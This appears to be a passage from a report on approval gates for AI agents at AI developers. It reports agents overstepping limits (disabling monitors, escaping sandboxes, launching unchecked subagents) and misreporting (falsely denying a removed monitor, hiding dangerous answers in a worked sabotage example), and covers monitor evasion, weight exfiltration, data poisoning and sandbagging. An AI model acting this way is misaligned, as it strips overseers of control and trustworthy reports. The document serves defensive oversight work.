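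In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 Registered Reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest that the gap may be partly due to fewer false positives, less selective publication of positive results, or both. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports for ideas they already doubt, so plan approval may not explain the whole difference.

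A fixed plan limits selective reporting because it settles which results count before anyone knows them. Suppose an agent tests a useless method in 20 independent ways, each with a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. The chance that at least one looks successful is 64%. If the approved plan names one of the 20 as the deciding test, the chance falls to 5%. The agent can still run the other 19, but it has to present them as extras. Similarly, a plan that called for averaging five runs would have made the reruns in Epoch AI's experiment pointless.

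The journal's promise to publish whatever the result also matters. *Registered Reports*, an editorial on the format, calls it a partial solution to a problem in scientific culture, which gives researchers few incentives to repeat earlier studies or report negative results. An AI company that approves plans but records only the successes would still have much of this problem. It should record the result of every approved experiment, including those that found nothing.

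The 44% figure does not establish that Registered Reports are better studies, because an experiment too small to detect a real effect also gives a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues' agents produced several such results honestly. Fixing the plan in advance also does not improve a poor question. Suppose an agent proposes to test a new model with 500 short questions in English, then runs exactly that test and reports every answer. The company still knows nothing about long answers or other languages. The person approving the plan has to notice what is missing, and may need to see which alternatives the agent rejected.

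Approving a good plan protects against departures from it only if somebody notices them. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' runs, the agent planned to evaluate three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some positive results from the first, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. A reviewer would have had good reason to approve the plan, since the original authors thought the agents' starting ideas were reasonable. An organisation should therefore require fresh approval when an agent drops a planned comparison or changes the measure of success.

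Plan approval also delays the start of work. Researchers preparing a Registered Report have to wait for review before they can begin, whereas an ordinary journal reviews finished work. This delay would matter more for agents because they work so quickly. The automated research system in *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) produced 166 papers in 417 hours. If a person had spent an hour reviewing each plan, the reviews would have taken 166 hours, but one full-time employee works only about 100 hours in that period.

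FARS uses AI reviewers instead. It turns each proposal into an ordered list of experiments, and a separate agent checks that the detailed plan for each one is faithful to the proposal. After the main experiments, the system checks whether the evidence justifies further analysis. But if a proposal repeatedly fails the initial quality check, the system accepts the best draft to avoid revising forever.

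Kirgis and colleagues' setup had a similar weakness. Agents could not start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. Neither rule is strictly a gate, because the work can go ahead without approval from anyone outside the system. A stricter version would send the proposal to a person or cancel it.

### Accepting the result

Before accepting a result, a reviewer needs to compare what the agent planned, what it ran and what it reported. The record of runs should come from the system that allocates computing time, not from the agent. FARS labels each computing task with the part of the plan it belongs to, so a reviewer can see if the agent used fifteen runs when the plan called for five.

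A program can do part of this comparison. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) gives a language model the final paper and the code and logs from every attempt, then has it determine whether the paper reports only the run with the best test score. This check would suit the reruns that Sol left out.

Even with access to the files, reviewers aren't reliable. Volunteers with research experience reviewed 140 of FARS's papers and could inspect the code, logs and raw results. They flagged integrity problems, such as invented citations and unverifiable results, in 39 papers (28%), despite FARS's internal checks. About two-thirds of the 140 papers had at least two reviewers, but the 39 papers received only 47 flags in total, so at most eight were flagged by more than one reviewer. Apparently reviewers often miss such problems or disagree about them.

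Better internal checks may mean that fewer faults reach a reviewer. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system that checks its measurements and can revise or stop an experiment. In their own comparison, its developers recorded 5 "issue events", against 11 to 27 for other automated research systems.

Automated error-checking has also improved quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports how well AI models find errors in papers that evaluate government policies. By July 2026 the best models found 99% of the errors, up from about 30% eighteen months earlier. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 over the past year. An organisation that once might have checked a sample of its agent-run experiments could now afford to check all of them this way.

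The 99% comes from test papers with one error each, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured the share of correct findings on a different model. A checker that finds nearly every error is less useful if it also reports many that don't exist. More importantly, a checker can find only errors that leave a trace in the files. If an agent generates no questions that would draw out long answers, the logs will still be complete and consistent, and nothing in them will look wrong.

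### Before anyone relies on the result

A sound result can still be a bad basis for a decision. According to Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world*, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one. They reached a near-perfect score in five days for $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the winning method on a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement.

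A reviewer who checked only the original experiment might have found nothing wrong with it. Before a method enters a training recipe, the reviewer therefore needs to see a trial on a model similar to the one the company will train. The trial should also measure things the method was not meant to change, because a method could raise the intended score while making the model slightly worse at reporting its own mistakes.

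Before accepting a result as support for a safety claim, a reviewer needs to know whether someone else would get the same answer. The weakest test is to recalculate the result from the saved data, as Obels et al. (2020) attempted for Registered Reports in psychology. This can expose mistakes in the final calculation, but not errors in the data themselves.

Rerunning the agent's code on a clean machine tests more. PaperBench, OpenAI's test of whether agents can replicate published AI research, reruns agents' submitted code this way, according to Scale's *OpenAI’s PaperBench*. A rerun would not reproduce a number that the agent typed in by hand or that depends on a file left on its own machine.

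But this would not expose the program that skips long answers, because the same code would skip the same answers on any machine and give the same low count. To catch it, someone has to write a new counting program from the approved plan, without using the agent's code, or read a sample of the answers. The original agent is a poor choice for this job, and so are other copies of its model, which may share its blind spots or goals. This kind of replication is slow even for experts, so an organisation has to choose which experiments to replicate.

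### Forty experiments and one decision

Suppose a company will release a new model only if 40 agent-run experiments find no more than 450 dangerous answers in total. Honest experiments would find 540, with 90 in each of the four experiments on the most dangerous subjects and 5 in each of the other 36. To get the model released, a saboteur has to hide at least 90 dangerous answers.

Reviewing the 40 summaries at 15 minutes each takes ten hours. Suppose the saboteur hides one-sixth of the dangerous answers in every experiment. The summaries of the four important experiments now show 75 each instead of 90, and the total is exactly 450, which only just meets the limit. The reviewer may find that suspicious, but each summary looks normal and the arithmetic is correct.

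The reviewers might instead spend the same ten hours of staff time on four reruns, at two and a half hours each. They write their own counting program and run it on the stored answers from the four important experiments. The program counts 360 dangerous answers, but the agent reported 300. Correcting only these four experiments raises the total to 510, which is enough to stop the release.

Reviewers can make an exact comparison using the stored answers, but the agent may have tampered with those too. If they generate new answers, the count will vary by chance. A shortfall of 15 in one experiment could easily be due to chance, but if dangerous answers occur independently, a total shortfall of 60 or more across the four experiments would happen by chance only about once in 100 times.

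Reruns also take computing time. Each FARS paper cost about $1,120, including the writing, so repeating four projects of that size would cost about $4,500. Rerunning experiments that train large models could cost far more.

An agent that expects these four reruns can leave the important experiments alone and hide all 90 answers in the other 36. That is half of what those 36 would find, so the agent could, for example, report no answers from 18 of them. The four planned reruns would miss this. One further rerun, chosen at random from the 36, would have a 50% chance of hitting an altered experiment, and four such reruns would have about a 95% chance. The agent should not learn which experiments will be rerun until it has submitted all its results.

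The company should choose the four important experiments from the plans, before it has any results. If it instead picks the experiments with the highest reported counts of dangerous answers, a saboteur can make an important one look unimportant by reporting 5 such answers instead of 90.

Reading all 40 summaries still has some value. A reader may notice that all the experiments used only English, which reruns would not reveal. But it is better to look for such gaps in the plans, because the company can still add the missing experiment before it has to decide.

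### What AI developers have published

No leading AI developer appears to have published a rule requiring approval for agent-run experiments at any of these three points, or figures on how often such approval catches a fault. Developers have published more about how they approve model releases, but by then a faulty result may already have shaped the evidence behind the release decision. Anthropic said in February 2026 that people took part in every critical piece of research, but a person can take part without having to approve anything or leaving a record.

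METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. In its November 2026 report, METR concluded that human researchers remained in control and mostly used AI as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

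Human control may well include informal sign-off, such as when a researcher decides whether an agent's idea deserves more chips. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it does. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot from METR's report and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research would help others go faster.

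Anthropic's trial of the teaching method on a production model is a published example of testing a result before relying on it, but it doesn't show that every recipe change gets such a trial. The most detailed published designs for approving experiments come from automated research systems such as FARS, in which AI agents approve them. A developer could provide some of the missing public information, without revealing its methods, by publishing how often independent reruns change the results of agent-run experiments.

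## Which privileged actions should need a second approval?

Reviewers of code, commands and experiments face so many items that they tire or skim. Privileged actions are much rarer, so a second person can examine each one carefully. If a company handles 40 such requests a week and the second approver spends 15 minutes on each, the reviews take ten hours a week. Spending the same time on each of the 10,000 monthly code changes in the earlier example would take 2,500 hours a month.

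A second approval is most useful for actions that are few, consequential and hard to reverse. Unlike a bad merge, copying the model weights to someone else's server can't be undone. Ideally, ordinary work also seldom requires these actions, so an unexplained request stands out. At an AI developer, five kinds of action fit this description reasonably well.

| Action | Why it is a natural gate | Longer plans that depend on it |
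|---|---|---|
| Reading or moving model weights | The files sit in a few places, and most staff can use a model without touching them | Running a copy outside the company, or an unmonitored copy inside it |
| Issuing credentials | A few central systems issue them, and most tasks need no new lasting access | Any plan that needs more access than the agent's task, including impersonating an approver |
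| Changing monitoring | A small team maintains it, and few tasks require less of it | Any plan with many steps that a monitor might notice |
| Starting a large training run | Somebody has to allocate the chips, usually after weeks of preparation | Passing a hidden goal or a backdoor to a later model |
| Promoting a model to wider use | A company makes only a few such decisions a year | Anything the model can do only with access to staff, customers or their systems |

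### Model weights and credentials

An agent has to get its weights out of the company before it can run a copy of itself elsewhere. In February 2026, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect model weights. One of them, approval by a second employee, also covers other sensitive resources.

Most of the other controls restrict what someone can do after getting an approval, or without asking for one. Only company-managed devices can log in to systems containing the weights, and anyone using a privileged cloud account has to log in again every hour. The network also limits how fast data can leave. Model weights fill several terabytes. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying three terabytes would take about three and a half days, and the security team would have a good chance of noticing.

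These limits matter because an approver decides who gets access but can't control how they use it. An approver might rightly let an engineer in to repair a server, and an agent working in the engineer's session could then use that access for something else. The hourly login shortens the time the agent has to do this, and the slow network reduces what it could gain.

Anthropic did not expect these controls to stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The company seems to have had people in mind, but an AI agent that maintains the servers a model runs on would have the same kind of access. The controls may therefore offer the least protection against the agents that are best placed to misuse that access.

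The remedy is to give fewer accounts standing access, which is access they never have to request. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security push that began in early April. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for listing what is allowed.

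OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives multi-party approval and detailed logging as examples of how the company controls access to unreleased weights. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company also reported reducing standing privileges in its research systems.

Access to other information may have been much looser. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the company, who said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many of its projects. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. If the five people are right, an agent with an ordinary employee's access could have gathered much of what it needed for a longer plan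 without asking anyone for approval.

A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity. People can't approve every credential, because software creates short-lived ones automatically throughout the day. A company could require two approvals only for credentials that are long-lived or that give access to model weights, monitoring or the approval gates.

Creating accounts and issuing access tokens should need a second approval, because every other two-person rule depends on this one. An agent that can create an account for a fictitious engineer, or obtain a real engineer's token, can approve its own requests, and the log will show two different names. Anthropic's employees log in with physical security keys. Requiring approvers to touch such a key for each privileged request would make them much harder to impersonate, though an agent could still persuade a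 careless approver to touch the key.

### The October 2026 monitoring cases

A multi-step plan is easier to carry out when fewer of its steps are visible. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring during ordinary coding work.

In the first case, on 3 October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent was repairing an internal testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's Slack chats, and it decided that this also covered automatic alerts to the security team. Gulf News' *OpenAI reveals how its own AI agents bypassed safety monitoring* reports that the agent suppressed the alerts. In the second case, on 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent was moving a program to a new system. It removed the program's safety monitor while copying from an existing example, then told the user that it had not.

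Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. But they "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them", according to a company statement in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

Both cases would have fallen under a rule that nobody may reduce monitoring without the consent of the team that relies on it. The GPT-6.1 Sol agent would have had to ask the security team, which would have known immediately whether it wanted to stop receiving alerts. The employee who assigned the task could not have given this permission, even if they had wanted to. For the program that lost its monitor, the approver would have had to inspect the program itself, because the agent's description of it was false.

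Software has to enforce this rule. Neither agent seems to have thought it was exceeding its instructions, so telling agents to ask before they change monitoring would rely on the same judgement that failed here. After the incidents, OpenAI updated its automated code review to detect and block attempts to turn off safety monitoring.

Code review can't catch everything, because some software never goes through it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company plans to automatically terminate tasks that don't meet its safety conditions. This could catch cases that code review misses, because a system can detect that a running task is unmonitored, whatever the cause.

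OpenAI has not established why the agents acted as they did. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company suggests the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but it is also testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so.

If honest agents also persist too much, such acts would be weaker evidence of sabotage, like the over-eager requests discussed earlier. The approver should refuse them whether or not they are sabotage.

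A patient saboteur would probably weaken monitoring rather than switch it off. It might raise a monitor's alert threshold, or propose checking a smaller sample of sessions to save money. The approval rule should therefore cover any change, however small, that reduces what a monitor checks or reports.

An approver can test such a change on recorded incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. An approver could run the same replay before and after a proposed change to see whether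 the alert still arrives on time. The approver would need many different recordings, including some the agent has never seen, because an agent could design a change that preserves the alerts for one known incident and loses others.

### Training runs and the central halt

A saboteur that wants later models to share its goals has to influence how the company trains them, but it may not need to insert anything obviously malicious. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments (tasks with automatic scoring) in which models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to tamper with its own scoring, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat. Anthropic's staff had produced the flawed environments by accident, so a saboteur could add a few more without attracting much suspicion.

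These small flaws come together in a large training run, and they can't affect the new model until the run starts. Before then, the approver can examine the environments, the data and the experiments behind the recipe together. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged problems in over 10% of those in use and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before being used in another run.

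Even so, some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automatic system's warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It could also require a second person to agree to each dismissal, which would take much less time than having two people review every environment. If the system flagged 100 of 1,000 environments and reviewers wanted to dismiss 30 of the warnings, the second person would check only those 30.

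A bad training run can sometimes be undone. In February, Anthropic noticed that a version of Claude Mythos Preview had learned to game its training, so it discarded three days of work and resumed from an earlier version. But a hidden goal that doesn't show during training might go unnoticed until other teams have used the model to write code and generate data, when undoing the run would be far harder.

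*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI has described rigorous safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities emerge in complex ways, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An approved safety case may therefore still be wrong.

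A system called Control Room enforces the requirement. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an identification number. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still authorised. A monitoring system can stop the job by sending Control Room the number, and Control Room then refuses all the job's later requests. If Control Room fails, every request is refused. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers data processing, training and evaluation across the company's research infrastructure.

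This is close to Anderson's reference monitor. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs its models because that software has fewer, more uniform routes to protect than research code, which is scattered and changes often. The main difference from Anderson's design is that output can continue for up to 35 seconds after the instruction to stop. To handle the volume of requests, the system briefly reuses earlier authorisations, a shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

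An incident in September shows why a central halt was needed. A model in training got through a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

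Control Room would have shortened the final step, but a person or system still has to decide that a job should stop. Halting a model's output doesn't stop a program the model has already launched. A valid number shows only that a job has an approved safety case, so an agent might run a different experiment under the same approval. To prevent this, OpenAI could compare each job's code and data with those its safety case describes.

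### Moving a model from research to staff and customers

OpenAI divides a model's development into three stages. The model works in isolated environments during research, employees use it for practical work during internal deployment, and people outside the company can use it during external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. The review considers whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access.

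Moving a model from research to staff use deserves as much attention as releasing it to the public. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's policy, employees can at that point give the model access to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. The company then relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's own behaviour.

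Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a capable model deployed internally could quietly damage research. A model kept in isolation would have far fewer opportunities to do so, so nearly all diffuse sabotage of a company's work depends on the model first being promoted to internal use. But the reviewers of that promotion can see only how the model has behaved so far, so they would pass a model that behaves well until staff start using it.

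OpenAI reversed one model promotion in July 2026, when it paused staff use of an experimental model designed to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for ways around it. In one case, it posted to public pages on GitHub after being told to use only Slack, and pausing the model could not take back what it had made public. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that the model had used and resumed limited internal deployment, as NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports.

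In September, OpenAI decided after its release review not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest about which actions it had taken than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It would also continue with a task without asking for permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the interview and welcomes the decision. The decision shows that the review can stop a commercially important model. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the agent that on 6 October removed a monitor and falsely denied doing so. A model can therefore pass the review and still do some of the things that led OpenAI to reject its successor.

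OpenAI adds that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about the stages, and that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording allows a promotion that neither body examines. A stricter rule would require approval from both the team that wants to use the model and someone who gains nothing from an early launch. In the running example, the second approver for the release decision would be the person who insists on seeing an independent rerun of the count of dangerous answers.

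### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act contains a two-person rule, but it covers none of these five actions. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

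Even within biometrics, the rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scanner at an office door. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The EU has postponed the rule's start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

AI developers could still adopt the act's requirement that two people verify separately, which is stricter than asking a second person to endorse the first one's decision. The act's introductory text allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. For an AI agent's privileged request, the equivalent would be to count the employee who assigned the task as one of the two, but that employee may already have accepted the agent's explanation.

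### When there is no time for a second approval

The main objection to requiring a second approval is that an emergency may not leave time to get one. An engineer who sees model weights leaving the network at three in the morning should not have to wait for a colleague to wake up before responding.

This objection is strongest against rules that treat every change alike. Cutting off a network connection, cancelling a credential or halting a training run reduces what an agent can do, and the company can usually reverse it the next day. One person, or an automatic system, should be able to take these steps alone. Restoring the connection or restarting the run should need two approvals. An agent could misuse a halt to disrupt safety research, so somebody should also review halts, but the review can happen afterwards.

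OpenAI set a default along these lines in August 2026. When its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default matters because people who are unsure tend to wait, as seems to have happened during the two and a half hours in September. No second approval was slowing the response then, so clearer authority to stop might have helped more than fewer approvers.

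Some emergencies require more access. A fault in the monitoring system might bring down a service that customers depend on, and the only engineer awake may need to switch off part of the monitoring. A rota of approvers would solve many of these cases. If each of three approvers has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes, and their absences are independent, nobody will answer in time in about one in 1,000 emergencies. The approvers should work in different time zones, since otherwise all three may be asleep.

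For the remaining cases, an organisation can offer emergency access that must be reviewed afterwards, a stricter form of the override in NIST's catalogue. The engineer states a reason and gets access without a second approval, but only to the affected system and only for, say, an hour. The security team is notified immediately, and someone who was not involved reviews the record the next working day. An agent could fake or cause an emergency, so only people should be able to invoke this access, using a physical key, and the reviewer should check who first reported the problem.

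The organisation should count how often engineers use emergency access. Using it twice a year leaves the normal approval rule intact, but weekly use means that either ordinary approval takes too long or engineers are using emergency access because it is more convenient.

Reviewing emergency access after it is used deters people better than it deters AI systems. An employee who abuses the access can expect to lose their job, but a model that needs it only once may have achieved its goal before the review begins. The review also can't retrieve weights that have left the company. Emergency access should therefore exclude actions that nobody can undo. An engineer could use it to restart the servers that hold the weights, but would still need a second person's approval to copy anything from them.

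## Which diffuse threats actually pass through a gate?

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report sets out eight pathways from sabotage to catastrophe. Comparing them with the four kinds of gate gives a rough idea of how much sabotage the gates could cover. Anthropic chose the pathways to be representative, so that a strong case against each would give fairly high assurance overall. Each pathway makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by leaving the company with a safety method that doesn't work, but none is a catastrophe in itself.

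Anthropic rated the acts and monitoring in the table below. The weight on monitoring is how much monitoring and related safeguards add to the company's confidence that a pathway is not a major risk. Anthropic did not assess gates in this way, so the last two columns are a separate judgement, based on the two conditions for a funnelled threat.

| Pathway | Frequency and complexity of acts | Weight on monitoring | Gate the harm must pass | Recognisable there? |
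|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High, low | Weak | None, except for faulty code or data that the agent submits | Rarely |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low, high | Moderate | Experiment sign-off | Usually, if someone repeats the experiment independently |
| Code backdoors for later models | Low, high | Moderate | Merge approval | Sometimes |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Moderate, moderate | Moderate | Approval of a training run and its data | Crude examples yes, subtle ones only in combination |
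| Copying the weights out and operating independently | Low, high | Moderate | Privileged action | Yes |
| Running a persistent unmonitored copy inside the company | Moderate, high | Weak | Privileged action | Yes, when the copy starts |
| Research sabotage at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Whatever gates that developer has | As for the same act at Anthropic |
| Slanting decisions in major governments | High, moderate | Weak | An official's approval of the decision | Rarely |

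Anthropic rates monitoring as weak for three pathways, and gates would help much with only one, the launch of an unmonitored internal copy. A single successful launch could have serious consequences, and an alarm afterwards may come too late. A gate acts before the launch. In the government pathway, Anthropic can see little of how officials use its models. With diffuse sandbagging, the company can see many of the acts but can't tell them from ordinary mistakes, and a reviewer at a gate would have the same trouble.

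Complex sabotage gives a model many chances to make a mistake that someone could notice. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main one, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. But a model doesn't need that skill to leave a bug in a program. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that its argument about a small number of acute acts "does not directly address risks from diffuse, simple misaligned actions". For those, it relies on its evidence about the model's goals.

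### Threats that need a conspicuous act

Some sabotage requires an action that hardly any honest task would involve. Copying the model weights is the clearest example. Another is starting an unmonitored copy of the model inside the company, because the copy needs either its own chips or privileged access to the software that runs the model. Gates on weights, credentials and computing time suit both threats.

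These threats were already fairly concentrated without a gate, though. Anthropic thinks that a model trying to copy its weights would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded, and that monitoring would more likely than not detect a failed attempt. A gate makes the organisation more likely to catch a threat it already had a fair chance of catching, but does not make a diffuse threat concentrated.

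The improvement could still be large for the unmonitored copy. Anthropic notes that chips are so valuable that many of its employees might notice and investigate unexpected use. Suppose staff would notice 90% of such copies within a week. Without a reviewer, every copy would have time to do damage, 90% of them for up to a week and 10% for longer. If a reviewer refuses 60% of launches, those copies never run, 36% run for up to a week, and 4% run for longer.

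The agent must not be able to control the gate. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had the opportunity to perform most of the actions in the pathways, so the company could not rule out any pathway based on the model's limited access alone. But the model did not have permission to manage access controls. An agent with that permission could give itself the chips and credentials it needed without making a conspicuous request.

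A later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, showed this problem on a small scale. Anthropic reports that monitoring found very rare cases in which the model launched subagents with permission checks turned off. These and other cases, in which it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions (single responses from the model). They were aimed at finishing the user's task. At a million completions a day, that rate would still allow up to 100 cases a day, so a single case is weak evidence of sabotage. The software that starts subagents could block any launch without permission checks, whatever the reason for the request.

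Targeted sabotage of safety research is also concentrated. Anthropic has in mind acts such as tampering with a few experiments to reverse their outcome, which would look fairly clearly misaligned to anyone who saw them. The company tries not to rely heavily on any one result, and it investigates a finding in more ways as more comes to depend on it. A saboteur therefore has to find an important experiment that nobody will check thoroughly. Independent reruns before sign-off make such an experiment harder to find.

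If the experiment is sound but the agent's interpretation of it is wrong, a rerun would reproduce the numbers exactly and leave the misleading conclusion in place. Anthropic expects monitoring to be less effective when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results, and the same is true of gates.

A backdoor in the company's software normally has to pass merge approval. Anthropic says security-relevant code gets reviewed much more consistently than early research code. The backdoor must also be much easier for a later model to find than for the company's staff, which probably requires planning or many attempts. But a single backdoor can look like an honest security bug, and a reviewer can spot one built from several innocent changes only by examining them together. Limits on network traffic give some protection even if every reviewer misses the backdoor.

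### Poisoned data

A model that writes or edits training data could try to give its successors a goal of its choosing, perhaps one that appears only in certain circumstances. To do this, it has to get its examples into a dataset, and they have no effect until a training run uses them. The examples must therefore pass a gate before they can do harm, but it is difficult to recognise them as harmful there.

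Anthropic points out that the saboteur would have to make each example subtle and also keep the number that look suspicious too small to prompt an investigation. In February, the company ran automatic filters over much, but not all, of its training data, and people regularly spot-checked it. Anthropic expected these checks to catch most attempts to insert egregiously harmful examples or large amounts of suspicious data, but did not think they were enough to rule out the risk.

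Reading a sample of the data often catches crude poisoning but usually misses subtle poisoning. Suppose 500 of a dataset's 100,000 examples are poisoned and a reviewer reads 500 chosen at random. The reviewer has about a 92% chance of reading at least one poisoned example, and so of catching the attack if poisoned examples are obvious. If the reviewer recognises only 2% of the poisoned examples they read, the chance of catching the attack falls to about 5%.

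It is less certain whether a set of subtle examples could do serious damage. In February, Anthropic thought it would be hard for undetectably subtle poisoning to outweigh ordinary training on any significant quantity of clean data. In April, it described a related but accidental failure called proxy misalignment, in which each piece of data may look benign but the data as a whole leads the model to generalise badly. For example, a model may learn to refuse too much if its examples of refusing and helping are poorly balanced. Anthropic expected these problems to be relatively mild, since it saw no reason for them to be strategic or consistent.

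A saboteur could create an imbalance like this on purpose and choose which behaviour to distort. A reviewer reading the examples one by one would find nothing to reject. A better check would be to train two small models, one with the agent's examples and one without, and compare how they behave. To find a hidden goal that appears only in certain circumstances, testers would have to try those circumstances, and small models may not react to the data as a large one would. Anthropic hoped two research methods would help by the time a poisoned model was ready for use. One compares the internal workings of two models, and the other traces a model's behaviour back to the examples that caused it.

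The gate's records would help too. Changing a model's goals takes much more data than one session can produce, so the poisoned examples would probably come from many sessions. If the organisation records which model wrote each example, it can remove everything a given model contributed and repeat the test, without having to identify the bad examples individually.

### Threats that no gate can recognise

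Most diffuse sandbagging produces nothing that a reviewer could reject. Suppose a researcher asks an agent for ways to test whether a new model is deceptive. The agent suggests five reasonable methods and leaves out the best one. The researcher picks one of the five, another person approves the plan, the experiment runs as planned, and the result is accurate. Every gate has worked, but the company has a weaker test than the agent could have given it.

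A merge gate also does little to stop delay. If an agent takes four weeks over a safeguard it could have finished in one, the code may still be excellent when it reaches the gate. The reviewer would then have no reason to reject it, and rejecting it would only cause more delay. The log would record when the work started and finished, but not how long it should have taken.

Slanted advice does harm by changing what people believe. In the government pathway, a model influences which information and ideas reach important officials over many interactions. An official's signature on the resulting decision is a kind of gate, but the official judges that decision in light of briefings the model helped write. Reviewers could recognise the harm only if they knew about the subject from another source.

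Almost all advice must eventually pass a gate, because it has no effect until somebody acts on it. But this meets only one of the two conditions for a funnelled threat. To recognise bad advice at the final decision, the reviewer would have to know what the decision would have been with good advice. If the advice left out an idea, the reviewer would have to think of it, which is close to doing the work again.

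Anthropic considers the government pathway low-risk mainly because it has found no sign of the necessary goals and because governments use AI cautiously, though that caution may not last. An official can also ask for competing briefings from people or models that have not seen each other's work. This is a sensible precaution but not a gate, because nobody is in a position to refuse a slanted briefing.

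In April, Anthropic said that its threat model did not cover "honest mistakes". But an observer can't tell whether a model is sandbagging or making an honest mistake. The distinction matters less for threats with a recognisable gate, since a reviewer should refuse a bad training example or an unmonitored copy whether or not it was deliberate.

### Four simulated cases

We can test this grouping on behaviour that nobody chose with gates in mind. In summer 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues published four case studies of leading models acting as autonomous agents in high-stakes simulations. Across them, agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, and coached whistleblowers. Because these were simulations, they don't show how often models do such things in ordinary work.

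A merge gate works well for the covert code changes if code has to be merged before anyone uses it. An agent that hides a change has probably left it out of its description, and a reviewer can notice that the description doesn't match the code. If the agent can edit the running program directly, the same change never goes through a gate. So which group code sabotage belongs to depends on whether the organisation lets unreviewed code take effect.

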